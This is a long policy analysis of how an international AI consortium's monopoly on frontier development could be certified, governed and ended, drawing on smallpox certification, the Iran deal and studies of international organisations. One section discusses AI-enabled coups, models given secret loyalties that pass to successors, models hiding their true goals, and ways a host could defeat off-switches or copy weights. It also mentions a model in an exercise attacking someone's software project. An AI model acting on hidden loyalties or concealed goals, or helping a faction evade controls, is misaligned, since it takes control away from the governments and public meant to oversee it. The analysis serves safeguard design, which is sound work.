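A list of individually reasonable conditions can be nearly impossible to complete. Suppose a treaty has seven conditions, as many as the 5+2 agenda, and the parties have an 80% chance of meeting each one within ten years. If the conditions are independent, the parties have about a 21% chance of meeting all seven. Conditions can also lapse after they are met. Security Council Report (2026) quotes the High Representative's warning of a "creeping deconstruction" of Bosnia's state institutions. If each of the seven conditions independently held 90% of the time, all seven would hold at once about 48% of the time.

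The members of an AI consortium would have a stronger reason to delay than anyone in these cases, because they would share the monopoly's gains. A member could prolong the monopoly without voting to keep it, by underfunding its own regulator and failing the drills every year while expressing regret.

Drafters can reduce this risk by keeping the list short. Control over training runs, chip accounting, security, incident response and defences belong on it, because opening the field without them would add to the danger. Employment and the distribution of power matter just as much to most people, but governments could deal with them through separate obligations that don't delay the end of exclusivity. However, outsiders would then lose some of their leverage over governments that ignored those obligations.

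A treaty could also judge each country separately, so that a weak regulator in one country would prolong the ban on frontier development only for that country's companies. Other countries would still have to keep their model weights from reaching it, because a stolen model could run there with no effective regulator to stop it.

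## Deciding who certifies the conditions and who ends the monopoly

Even a short list of release conditions has no effect until someone rules on whether the conditions are met, and that process involves four roles. Someone has to produce the evidence, for example by training models with the consortium's safety method and testing them. Someone has to assess whether the evidence is sound. A certifier then formally determines whether a condition holds, and someone decides whether exclusivity should end.

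Certifying a condition and ending exclusivity are separate acts. A certifier could find that outside developers use the safety method reliably, and governments could still keep the ban because a war had broken out. Governments could also end the ban without a positive finding because they feared a country outside the treaty was about to overtake them. If governments also do the certifying, they can present a political choice as a scientific one. This is harder when different people hold the two roles, because everyone can see when politicians have overruled the experts.

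### Who could fill each role

| Candidate | Expertise | Access to evidence | Independence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The consortium's own scientists | Highest | Complete | Lowest | Weak |
| An independent expert commission | High, if it can recruit | Whatever the treaty guarantees | High, if members have no stake in the result | Moderate |
| National AI security institutes | High in testing | Depends on developers and governments | Separate from the consortium, but they answer to its owners | Strong at home, weaker abroad |
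| Member governments | Low without advisers | Good, through their rights as owners and their intelligence agencies | Low, because they share the profits | Strong among their own citizens, weak among outsiders |
| The UN Security Council | Very low | None of its own | Low, because its members pursue national interests | Wide legal authority, but few countries have a seat |

The consortium's scientists would have the best access to evidence about whether the conditions have been met, because the ban stops anyone else from training a comparable model. They would hold the weights, the training records and the results of failed experiments. They would also have the strongest interest in the answer, because when the ban ends they will face competitors and may lose funding, influence and the chance to work on the best models in the world.

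The consortium's interests can bias its safety judgments in either direction. It has a reason to say its own next model is safe, because it wants to build it, and a reason to say other developers can't work safely. A certifier therefore can't correct for the bias just by discounting the consortium's reassurances.

The consortium's staff would have a stake in their employer's future, and a treaty can't change that. It could, however, give outside certifiers the right to read all the records, run their own tests on the models and interview staff in private. Independent experts may be scarce by the time they are needed, and contracts under the MAGIC plan would keep the consortium's former staff from similar work, so drafters would need to exempt work for the certifier.

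National institutes such as AISI already do some of this, but each works for a government that would part-own the consortium. An institute can also become involved in the events it has to assess, as AISI did in July 2026 when a model in one of its exercises attacked a stranger's software project. An assessment by several institutes from rival countries, working from the same records, would be more convincing than an assessment by one.

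The Security Council can bind every UN member state, which no consortium could do alone. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, and Forethought cites the risk of stalemate there as a drawback of a UN-led project. If the Council imposed the ban worldwide without an end date, lifting it would require another vote, which any permanent member could veto.

Member governments are the natural choice to make the final decision, since they have to enforce the outcome. They are also unlikely to give up that power. Finke expects states to see an expert council's binding verdict as a limit on their sovereignty, which would make them less likely to join.

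### Counting the votes

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. To be in good standing, a country must not attack the members or train frontier models without permission. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, but companies would get none. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. "Major decisions", including amendments to the treaty, would need two-thirds.

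If countries buy the whole 23%, everyone except the United States holds 48% of the votes, so no major decision can pass without American consent. The United States can't pass one alone either, and even with all eight other founders it would have 67%, barely over the threshold. If one founder with an average share refused, the total would fall to about 65%, below the threshold.

If companies buy the whole 23%, only 77 of the 100 percentage points carry votes. The American share of the vote rises to 52/77, or 67.5%, which is above the two-thirds needed to amend the treaty alone. Other countries would need to buy more than one point to prevent this, because the American share is exactly two-thirds when 78 points carry votes. The United States could also have this power on the first day, before any of the 23% is sold, unless unsold equity counts in the total.

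The draft treaty is also unclear about whether the 10% carries votes. It makes votes proportional to equity but lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, and many countries in good standing won't be members. If their equity carries no votes, the American position is even stronger.

| Equity that carries votes | US share of the vote | Can the US pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|
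| All of it | 52/100 = 52.0% | No |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 52/90 = 57.8% | No |
| All except the 23% open to buyers | 52/77 = 67.5% | Yes |
| All except both | 52/67 = 77.6% | Yes |

As a safeguard, MacAskill's main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, so the United States would have to persuade five of the other eight, and any four founders could block a decision. The draft treaty attached to the same note omits this requirement. The omission is probably an oversight, because MacAskill wants "meaningful constraints on US power" over the most important decisions, but the treaty is the text governments would sign.

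The safeguard might not cover every decision that affects how the monopoly ends. The draft's list of major decisions omits changing the compute threshold, approving an outsider's training run, and appointing the expert committee that may decide when AGI has arrived. That committee's finding would start the five-year countdown to definitive arrangements. If a simple majority is enough for these decisions, the United States could delay the countdown by choosing sceptical experts. It could also let a favoured company build frontier AI without formally ending the consortium's exclusivity.

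Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that decides by consensus. The United States and China would each have a veto, as would any government that joined later. A Coalition Technical Body would evaluate models and propose changes to the limits, but either the United States or China could veto its proposals. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and could dismiss them early. A Director-General who wanted a second term would have to satisfy both governments.

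This plan deals well with access to information. The United States and China would each run their own verification and receive everything the technical body learned, so neither would have to trust the other's account. But the same two governments would gather the evidence, assess it and decide how to respond. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore them.

Two rivals with vetoes are less likely than one dominant shareholder to end the ban too early. They are also more likely to keep it after it has served its purpose, because either could demand concessions on trade or Taiwan in return for its vote.

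### How smallpox experts certified eradication

The eradication of smallpox is the best precedent for separating these roles. Once the disease was gone, every country could stop vaccinating against it and checking travellers' vaccination certificates. But governments would do this only if they believed it was gone, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had run the campaign. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter in a history of the programme, reports that the programme's staff knew others might think WHO had a vested interest in declaring success.

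National health authorities therefore produced most of the evidence, with help from WHO. In the last countries to have the disease, searchers went from house to house. Elsewhere they looked for pockmarks on young children's faces, which would reveal a recent outbreak, and sent samples from suspicious rashes to laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow. In 1978 WHO offered $1,000 for a confirmed case, and nobody collected it. Rewards also helped check the searchers' work, because if villagers hadn't heard of the reward, the team had probably searched badly.

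International commissions of independent experts then read each country's report, chose which places to visit and judged whether the authorities would have noticed a case in the previous two years. A WHO group had adopted the two-year period in 1967 without much discussion, but experience supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, officials discovered outbreaks after they thought transmission had stopped, always within 34 weeks. WHO's smallpox staff came to believe that one year would be enough in countries with active surveillance, but they kept to two.

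The first smallpox commission, which visited South America in 1973, did poor work. Brazil was the main country under review, and its government insisted that its own secretary of public health chair the commission. Several members had worked on the eradication programme. The commission correctly found that smallpox was gone, but it did little to establish this, examining the records only superficially. It also recommended that the continent continue routine vaccination, which defeated much of the purpose of certification.

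WHO changed its approach for Indonesia in 1974 by asking Australia and Malaysia, which were at risk if smallpox was still spreading next door, to nominate members of the commission. Both nominees strongly doubted that smallpox was gone. One had heard rumours of cases in Sumatra, and the other thought the disease was almost certainly present in the slums of Jakarta. WHO's staff welcomed these doubts because other countries would trust a finding that had persuaded sceptics. The commission had to either declare itself satisfied or tell Indonesia what further measures would satisfy it.

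A Global Commission reviewed the results and certified the worldwide eradication of smallpox in December 1979, just over two years after the last natural case, in Somalia. Visiting commissions had certified 63 of the 79 countries that needed special scrutiny, and other reviews covered the remaining 16. The rest of the world's governments signed declarations. In May 1980 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO's member states vote, accepted the findings unanimously.

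The commissions that certified smallpox eradication were never fully separate from the WHO unit that ran the campaign. The unit decided when each country was ready for a visit, had a large say in who served on the commissions, and drafted the Global Commission's final report. The system still worked, partly because smallpox was unusually easy to certify. It had no animal hosts, and nearly everyone who could spread it had visible symptoms. Some local officials hid cases because they feared punishment, but no government stood to gain from keeping the disease. An AI model that can detect when it is being tested is harder to certify, and some governments will profit from the AI monopoly.

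The experts were also careful about what they certified. They declared that people no longer caught smallpox naturally, but made no claim about the virus in laboratory freezers, which nobody could fully check. The 1978 outbreak in Birmingham, which was associated with a university laboratory, therefore didn't invalidate their certification. An AI certifier would need to be just as precise. For example, it could certify a safety method for a certain range of models without implying that all stolen weights had been found.

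### How the Iran nuclear deal ended in a dispute

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked that Iran complied.

*Annex V* of the Iran nuclear deal set a Transition Day, on which the EU would lift further sanctions and the US government would ask Congress to repeal some of its own. It would come eight years after the deal took effect, or earlier if the IAEA reached the "broader conclusion" that all of Iran's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA could therefore bring the day forward, but couldn't delay it beyond eight years.

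The date came first. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to break its limits in 2019. The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* recounts that by 2022 the head of the IAEA was warning that Iran's programme was "galloping ahead" and that inspectors could see very little of it. A set of UN restrictions on Iran's missiles still expired on 18 October 2023. The EU controlled its own sanctions and kept them because Iran hadn't complied, as the Council of the EU's *Iran's nuclear agreement* explains.

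The UN's part in the deal was due to end two years later. Under the Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), the remaining provisions would terminate ten years after the deal took effect, unless the old UN sanctions had returned by then. Any country in the deal could start the process of restoring them by notifying the Council of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. A permanent member could therefore veto further relief but not the return of sanctions, which reversed the veto's usual effect.

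Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. A resolution to continue the sanctions relief got four of the nine votes it needed (Mishra, 2025). The old sanctions returned in late September, according to the United Nations, but several countries rejected the procedure as invalid. China, Iran and Russia argued, among other things, that the three European governments couldn't use it because they had stopped honouring the deal themselves. If that is right, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025; otherwise, the sanctions returned in time and it is still in force.

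Each side has acted on its own reading. In their *Letter dated 30 October 2025* (2025), China, Iran and Russia passed on their message to the IAEA that its mandate to report under the resolution had ended. Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025) reports that Russia complained of "a non-existent agenda item" at a Security Council meeting that December. Britain told a 2026 meeting that the resolution remained in force and six earlier ones had come back into effect, according to the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation*.

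The negotiators had set dates, a condition, a certifier and a default for the ending, but they hadn't given anyone the authority to rule on whether a notice was valid. The IAEA's duty to report rested on the disputed resolution, so the dispute also made it uncertain whether its reports would continue. A similar dispute over an AI treaty could be more dangerous. If one government believed exclusivity had ended, its companies might start large training runs, and it might turn the inspectors away.

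### A workable division of roles

The consortium, outside developers and national institutes could all produce evidence. The treaty should require the consortium to hand over all relevant evidence, including failed tests, and make withholding it a breach.

An independent commission of, say, fifteen experts could certify the conditions. The consortium's founders might appoint five, its other members five, and countries outside it five. None should own equity in the consortium or have worked there in the previous three years. Each should serve a single long term, so that nobody has to please a government to win reappointment. The commission should include people who doubt that frontier AI can ever be safe and people who think the ban should already have ended. As in the certification of smallpox eradication, small teams could examine the evidence and the full commission could then vote on their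 reports.

Certification might require ten of the commission's fifteen votes. If the commission didn't certify a condition, it would have to state what further evidence it needed. It should publish its reasons and any dissents so that governments can see why members disagree. If five members distrust an experiment, someone can repeat it. If they accept the results but think the remaining risk is too high, more experiments may not help, and governments have to decide how much risk to accept. Every member government should also receive a confidential version that includes details too dangerous to publish.

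Any three member governments could request a ruling, and the commission would have 180 days to give one. If it missed the deadline, the condition would remain uncertified, but the governments would receive the evidence and draft opinions. If they couldn't agree, the treaty's default would apply.

Governments could appeal within 30 days to a separate panel of judges, which would have 60 days to respond. A government would have to show that the commission had broken its rules, that a member had a conflict of interest or that someone had withheld evidence. The judges could order a new ruling but couldn't substitute their own view of the science. They would also settle disputes about whether any part of the treaty had expired, and inspectors would keep their powers until they ruled. Scher and colleagues propose a much faster procedure, in which a government must answer a complaint within five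 days. But the Executive Council then judges the complaint, and its consensus rule would presumably let the United States or China block a finding against itself.

Member governments would have 90 days after a final ruling to vote on ending exclusivity, and would have to publish their reasons if they did not follow the commission's finding. If Forethought's voting rules applied, drafters should add the missing founding-member requirement to the treaty and extend it to compute thresholds and permits for outsiders. Even then, the United States could refuse to end the monopoly after every condition had been certified.

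This procedure could take 360 days, even without a second ruling. By then, developers might have better algorithms and want to build more capable models than the finding covers. Each extra stage could also wrongly block a deserving case. If each of four stages blocked 10% of the deserving cases that reached it, only about 66% would get through.

The commission would also have an interest in prolonging the monopoly, because its members would lose their influence when it ended. And if all its experts made the same mistake, none would dissent, so others would have no warning.

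Enforcing the judges' rulings would also depend on the cooperation of the countries with the most chips. A clear ruling would make it harder for the United States or China to claim that it was acting legally, but if either rejected the ruling and began training, the judges could not stop it.

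## Keeping a temporary monopoly from becoming permanent

Exclusivity can outlast its purpose if a government openly breaks the treaty by ignoring a court ruling, but it can also do so without anyone breaking a rule, if the people who vote on it keep finding reasons to continue. Many international bodies have survived this way. An AI consortium poses a danger that those bodies did not, because the AI it builds could make one member, or the project's leaders, stronger than all the governments entitled to end it.

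### How entrenchment happens

The consortium's leaders would hold most of the evidence about danger, and they could benefit from this without lying. They could choose which experiments to run and publish the most alarming results just before a vote. Almost any result would help them, because they could cite poor progress in alignment research as evidence that the world still needs the ban, and good progress as evidence that the monopoly is working. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) points out that even in ordinary international organisations, officials can build up expertise that member governments find hard to match.

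Profits would give governments their own reason to keep the monopoly. If Forethought's project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, the United States would receive $520 billion for its 52% share. Countries in good standing would divide half of their 10% share equally. If there were 180 of them, each would get about $280 million from that half alone, which is more than Tuvalu's GDP. MacAskill intends these payments to discourage outsiders from racing or stealing weights, but they would also give nearly every government a stake in the monopoly. Once governments budget for this money, ending exclusivity would mean cutting spending or raising taxes.

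Staff and suppliers would depend on the consortium even more directly. Under the MAGIC plan, former employees can't do similar work elsewhere, so a rule meant to protect secrets would also give staff a reason to defend their employer. Forethought's project would hire one or more existing companies to develop its models. Governments might promise to buy very large numbers of chips in advance, and suppliers might agree to sell the most advanced ones to nobody else. Those suppliers would then have only one customer for their best chips and a strong reason to lobby for its survival.

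Organisations that finish their task also tend to look for another. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) calls this "infinite goal succession", a term from earlier research. NATO lost its main opponent when the Cold War ended, and went on to run military operations from the Balkans to Afghanistan. An AI consortium that had solved alignment could offer to stop AI cyberattacks, then to cure diseases, then to manage the economic upheaval its models had caused. Some of this might be worth doing, but little of it would require banning everyone else from building AGI.

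AI could eventually let leaders seize or keep power without persuading other people to help. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Leaders with sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people with systems that obey only them, and could keep the best capabilities in weapons design, hacking and strategy to themselves. They might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

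Some of the systems could have secret loyalties. A project leader who had replaced the engineers with obedient AI could order it to make the next model loyal to the leader. That model would help train its successor to have the same loyalty, and this would continue until a compromised model was running a country's weapons. In a consortium, the leader might be the project's director or the head of the government that hosts the data centres.

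Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a fast intelligence explosion after which the first project to build AGI would, at some point, determine what happens to the world and could choose whether to return power to others. A sunset clause would work only if the project's leaders wanted it to. If progress were slower or less concentrated, other governments would have more time to notice and respond.

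Forethought's publications differ on whether this danger outweighs the benefits of a single project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralising development is probably harmful overall because it concentrates power. MacAskill tentatively favours an international project, but tells American readers that the plan would let their country "entrench its dominance in AI". That argument may be the one most likely to persuade the United States to join, and it gives the other members good reason to insist on safeguards before they sign.

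### How often international organisations end

Political scientists long assumed that international organisations rarely die. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni tested this on organisations with at least three member states, a permanent office, and regular meetings and budgets. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) added a category for organisations that carry on without achieving much. Debre and Dijkstra studied what helps an organisation survive, and later compared major and minor organisations in *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre 2022). They count an organisation as major if it has at least half the world's states as members, strong powers such as binding arbitration, or at least 50 staff.

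| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 organisations founded from 1815 to 2005 | 218 (39%) had ended by 2015, at an average age of 23 |
| Gray | 70 economic organisations, 1948 to 2013 | About 52% alive, 38% "zombies" and 10% dead |
| Debre and Dijkstra | 150 organisations, 1815 to 2014 | 89 alive, 36 dead, 16 replaced and 9 absorbed by others |
| Dijkstra and Debre | 534 organisations, 153 of them major | 10% of major and 33% of minor organisations dead |

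The totals differ partly because the researchers define death differently. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 218 include 61 organisations that were replaced by a successor and 40 that merged with or were absorbed by another body. This distinction matters for an AI consortium because it could close while its monopoly passed to a new organisation. *Governance abhors a Vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2024) examined 26 major organisations that had ended and found that legal arrangements and assets continued elsewhere in 21 cases.

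The zombie trade organizations in Gray's study still held meetings, but their members traded less with one another than a standard economic model predicted from their size, distance, language and history. A zombie trade organization wastes some money and a few officials' time. A zombie consortium would do much more harm, because it would keep everyone else out of frontier AI while its own safety research stalled, leaving the release conditions unmet.

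A consortium would almost certainly have more than 50 staff, and organisations that large rarely die. In Debre and Dijkstra's full model for 1945 to 2014, they had about a ninth of the risk of death of smaller ones, other things being equal (e^−2.22 ≈ 0.11). The real effect may be smaller, because records of dead organisations are patchy and the researchers classed an organisation as small when they found descriptions of it but no sign of a large staff. Governments may also hire more people for organisations they already intend to keep.

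Only four of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 218 organisations ended because their founding treaty expired, including the European Coal and Steel Community in 2002. Most founders never set an end date, and the count leaves out how many did, so it doesn't show that expiry clauses fail. Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect of renegotiation clauses on survival, but they combined sunset clauses with ordinary amendment procedures. Their estimate is also so imprecise that it is compatible with such clauses cutting an organisation's risk of death by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

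Founders can't count on outside events to end the monopoly. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *What Kills International Organizations?* finds that outside shocks are a leading cause of death among these organisations, but Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect from wars between members or falling national incomes. The departure of one powerful member may not end the consortium either. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, the risk of death rises with the share of members that leave, but organisations tend to survive the loss of a regional power.

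### A bank, an emergency and a relief agency

Governments and bankers founded the Bank for International Settlements in 1930, mainly to handle Germany's reparations for the First World War. The payments stopped within about two years. The bank damaged its reputation in 1939 by transferring Czechoslovak gold to Nazi Germany's central bank. In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference, which designed the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, recommended liquidating the Bank for International Settlements "at the earliest possible moment".

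The resolution set no date. European central bankers defended the bank, and by 1948 governments had dropped the idea of closing it. The bank began handling payments between European countries, and it now hosts the committee that sets safety standards for banks worldwide. Gray cites it as a prominent example of an organisation that changed its mission when the old one became obsolete.

In November 1979, after Iranian students took hostages at the US embassy in Tehran, President Carter declared a national emergency and used it to freeze Iranian assets. By law, the emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency every year since. They typically explain that relations with Iran aren't yet normal and that the two countries are still carrying out the agreements that freed the hostages.

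An expiry date is a weak limit on a power if the person who uses the power can also renew it. The US president, for example, can renew a national emergency and veto a joint resolution of Congress to end it. An AI treaty should therefore give the consortium's managers no part in renewing exclusivity, and should prevent a member with a dominant share of the profits from renewing it alone.

The United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration did close. Forty-four governments created it in 1943 to bring food, medicine and other aid to countries freed from occupation. It depended on contributions that national legislatures had to approve, and the United States paid nearly three-quarters of them. American politicians objected to sending so much aid to countries under Soviet influence and refused to keep funding it. The agency ended its European operations in 1947 and shut down soon afterwards,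 although many people still needed help.

The International Refugee Organization was temporary. It had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949 and closed in 1952. Dijkstra and Debre explain that its members no longer saw a need for it and treated what they had spent on it as a sunk cost. The UN refugee agency continued many of its activities.

Someone who studied only the bank and the Iran emergency would conclude that temporary powers never end. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni criticises NATO research for this kind of error because it rarely compares NATO with alliances that dissolved. But her own dataset leaves out bodies that were temporary by design, such as the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and bodies created by other international organisations. Temporary bodies are the closest match for a temporary consortium, so omitting them probably makes planned endings look rarer than they are.

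### Money, evaluators and public reports

Funding that lapses has the best record of these safeguards, but it works only if the organisation needs the money. The European commission that controlled shipping on the lower Danube charged passing ships, could borrow from private lenders, and lasted from 1856 to 1939. An AI consortium could easily support itself by selling access to its models. The treaty should therefore require the consortium to give all its revenue to its members, forbid it to borrow, and make it ask for a new budget every year or two.

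One large contributor may not be able to close the consortium by refusing to pay. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency persuaded other governments to give more. A lapse in funding should stop only new training runs, because a consortium that couldn't pay its guards would soon lose its model weights to theft.

Members could weaken the profit motive by holding back part of each year's profits and paying it out only after exclusivity ends. The withheld share would have to be large to matter, and the delayed payout could tempt governments to end the monopoly too early.

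An evaluator with a separate budget would reduce the consortium's control of the evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a national AGI project have a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. Employees could also raise safety concerns through a channel where every concern must be resolved, and a representative could speak for anyone who wants to stay anonymous. The members of an international consortium should fund the evaluator several years ahead and guarantee its budget for some years after exclusivity ends. Otherwise its staff could lose their jobs by reporting that the ban was no longer necessary.

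The evaluator also needs a fast way to reach every government. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American system for urgent intelligence, set up in 1959, that cut the time for warnings to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. A similar system could send an AI warning to all members at the same time, so that the host government couldn't read it first and suppress it.

Public reports on capabilities, computing use and the rules the models follow would help people outside the consortium notice if it was entrenching itself. The reports would have to omit details that could help someone steal or copy a model. The consortium could use that exception to withhold much more, so the evaluator should decide what to leave out.

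### When one member has superior AI

All these measures depend on the consortium's leaders and host still needing other people's money, approval or labour. A government with far better AI than anyone else, and enough chips to run it, might need none of them. It could ignore a budget vote, break into the evaluator's computers or publish false reports that nobody could disprove. Safeguards that act directly on the technology are more likely to work, but each has a gap.

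If the off-switches in Forethought's plan work by sending a stop signal, the host can defeat them by cutting the cable that carries it. It would be safer to use chips that stop unless they regularly receive a new code that several governments must issue together. Cutting the cable would then shut the chips down. A superior AI might still find a flaw in the chips, and the host might have other chips outside the project, so the switches would probably only buy time. The other governments could also turn off the half of the project's computing capacity that Forethought would place outside the United States, but they might not be able to turn off the half they feared, which is inside it.

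Letting any single founder use the switch would create a different risk, that of wrongful shutdowns. If each of the nine had a 2% chance per year of using it wrongly, perhaps to extract a concession, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a given year would be about 17%. Requiring three governments to act together would lower that chance, but it would also slow their response to a real seizure.

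Under Forethought's plan, two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) would have to act together to unlock the encrypted weights. The standard way to arrange this in cryptography is to hide the key as a point on a secret curve, a polynomial of degree five, and give each founder a different point on it. Any six of the founders' points determine the curve and reveal the key, but five leave every possible key equally likely. Even a superintelligence couldn't work out the key from five points, though it could try to steal a sixth.

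The protection is much weaker while the model is in use. Current methods for running a large model on encrypted weights are too slow, so the project has to decrypt the weights first, and whoever controls the data centre could try to copy them then. Special chips can make copying harder, but the owner of the building has unlimited time to attack the chips. A member that had already copied one powerful model could use it to help train another, and the founders would hold no shares of the new model's key.

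Limits on whom the AI obeys could in principle survive a seizure. Forethought's draft treaty suggests rules to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person, and *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes that AI systems follow the law and refuse to insert secret loyalties into other models. Even a highly capable model would be useless to a usurper if it reliably refused illegal orders. The rules should also state what the model does if its managers say exclusivity continues but the member governments say it has ended.

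But auditors may not be able to confirm that a model has these limits. Researchers have built models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Someone who holds the weights could also retrain the model to obey.

Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to taking power. It argues that a leader acting alone could not remove some of them, including government oversight and terms of service built into the technology. This argument is more convincing when applied to a company director than to the head of the host government, who may control both the overseers and the buildings.

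The best protection is to prevent any one member from getting sole access to superior AI. Forethought recommends sharing capabilities among several independent groups and buying military AI from more than one provider. In a consortium, several founders could each run the latest model in data centres on their own territory, with their own engineers and evaluators. A government that tried to seize control would then face others with equally good AI. Remote access to a model in the host's data centre wouldn't achieve this, because the host could cut off access.

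This protection conflicts with splitting the weights. If no founder can run the model alone, the others can't use it to resist a member that has broken the rules. If several can, thieves have more places to steal it from, and each of those governments could misuse it. The members might keep the weights split while the model is too weak to help anyone seize power, then install working copies in several countries before it becomes strong enough. They would have to agree in advance when to make that change, and train nothing stronger until the copies were running, because a government already ahead would have little reason to let the others catch up.

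### Early signs

A consortium that is becoming permanent may still hold all its meetings and publish all its reports. Gray has proposed judging an organisation by how its meetings and activities change from its own historical baseline. The members of a consortium could record a baseline in the first year, before anyone had much reason to distort it, and watch for these changes:

- The consortium proposes stricter release conditions without new evidence of danger.
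- It takes on new tasks while progress on the original ones slows.
- Outside teams wait longer for permission to test its safety methods.
- Evaluators get access to new models later than before, or see fewer failed experiments.
- Governments begin to rely on its profits for routine spending.
- Managers replace security staff, auditors or engineers with AI that answers only to them.
- One member's armed forces or intelligence agencies receive new models before the other members do.
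- The host government postpones tests of the off-switches.

Most of these signs can have innocent causes. Researchers might tighten a condition for a good reason that they can't yet publish, and a test might be late because a switch needs repair. The treaty could require the evaluator to investigate each sign, and could raise the majority needed to renew exclusivity if the evaluator confirmed several. That would be too slow for early military access or a disabled off-switch. The evaluator should be able to suspend new training as soon as it confirms either one, while the other members are still strong enough to enforce the decision.

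## Keeping members from racing as the end approaches

The more confident members are that exclusivity will end, the more each gains by preparing for its end. One government might buy more chips than it needs, and another might let a laboratory start frontier research a year early. If enough members do this, the race the founders wanted to prevent will begin while the ban is still in force.

### The problem with a known last year

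Game theorists study this kind of problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating here means respecting the ban, and defecting means racing. Suppose two members each get 3 points a year if both respect the ban and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 points and the other gets 0. Each member gets more points by racing, whatever the other does, but both get fewer points if both race than if both respect the ban.

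Repeating the game can make restraint worthwhile, because a member that races this year can expect the other to race next year. But suppose both members know that exclusivity will end after ten years. In year ten, neither has to fear retaliation in a later year of the ban, so both race. In year nine, both know that they will race in year ten regardless, so they gain nothing from restraint and race then too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to year eight and so on back to year one. Real governments are unlikely to reason all the way back to the first year, but the last few years are still a weak point.

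### How uncertain the end has to be

Backward induction can't start if nobody knows which year will be the last. Let δ be the probability that exclusivity continues for another year. Suppose both members follow a "grim trigger" strategy, in which each respects the ban until the other races and then races every year after that. Call the yearly payoff R if both respect the ban, P if both race, and T for a member that races alone.

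A member that keeps respecting the ban can expect R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A member that races now gets T once and then P in each later year, or T + δP/(1 − δ) in total. Respecting the ban is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. The two members can therefore cooperate even if exclusivity has a 50% chance of ending each year. If a head start in AI raises T to 11, δ must be at least 8/10, or 0.8, so the yearly chance of ending can be at most 20%. If it raises T to 101, the limit is 2%. An uncertain end therefore does little to discourage racing when a head start is very valuable.

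The model also assumes that a member discovers the other's cheating after exactly one year. If discovery takes two years, the cheater collects T twice, and with T = 11 the requirement becomes δ² ≥ 0.8, or δ ≥ 0.89. If inspectors find the cheating within three months, the 0.8 threshold applies to each quarter, and a yearly δ of 0.8⁴, about 0.41, is enough. Faster inspection can therefore deter cheating even when the end is nearer.

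False alarms are a danger too. If inspectors have a 5% chance each year of wrongly accusing a member, and the others respond by defecting permanently (a "grim trigger"), cooperation has about a 40% chance of collapsing by mistake within ten years.

The model also omits a bigger problem, which is that a head start in AI might be impossible to recover from. The grim trigger works because the other member can push the cheat's payoff down to P by racing too. If the cheat stays ahead and keeps getting 11 points a year, no value of δ will deter it. Governments could also use sanctions or force to stop a cheat before it got that far. This would make cheating less attractive, but a threat to bomb a data centre could start a war.

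### How people play these games

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) describes an experiment with 390 students that compared games with fixed and random endings. Some students played games of one, two or four rounds and knew the length in advance. For the others, someone rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. The chance of continuing was zero, 1/2 or 3/4, so these games also averaged one, two or four rounds. The students changed partners after every game and earned money according to their points.

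After three games of practice, students in the four-round games cooperated 35% of the time in the first round and 11% in the last. In games with a 3/4 chance of continuing after each round, they cooperated 46% of the time in the first round and 35% in the fourth. Both kinds of game had an expected length of four rounds at the start, so the known ending probably explains the difference.

Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs with a continuation probability of 1/2. The grim-trigger threshold was above 1/2 for the first set, at (100 − 65)/(100 − 35), or 0.54, and below it for the second, at (100 − 75)/(100 − 45), or 0.45. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. This is a large difference for a small change in payoffs, but 19% is still low.

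More practice doesn't necessarily lead people to cooperate. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had each student play between 23 and 77 games with random endings. When the payoffs made cooperation unsustainable in theory, it fell to low levels as the students gained experience. When cooperation was sustainable in theory, even experienced students often failed to achieve it.

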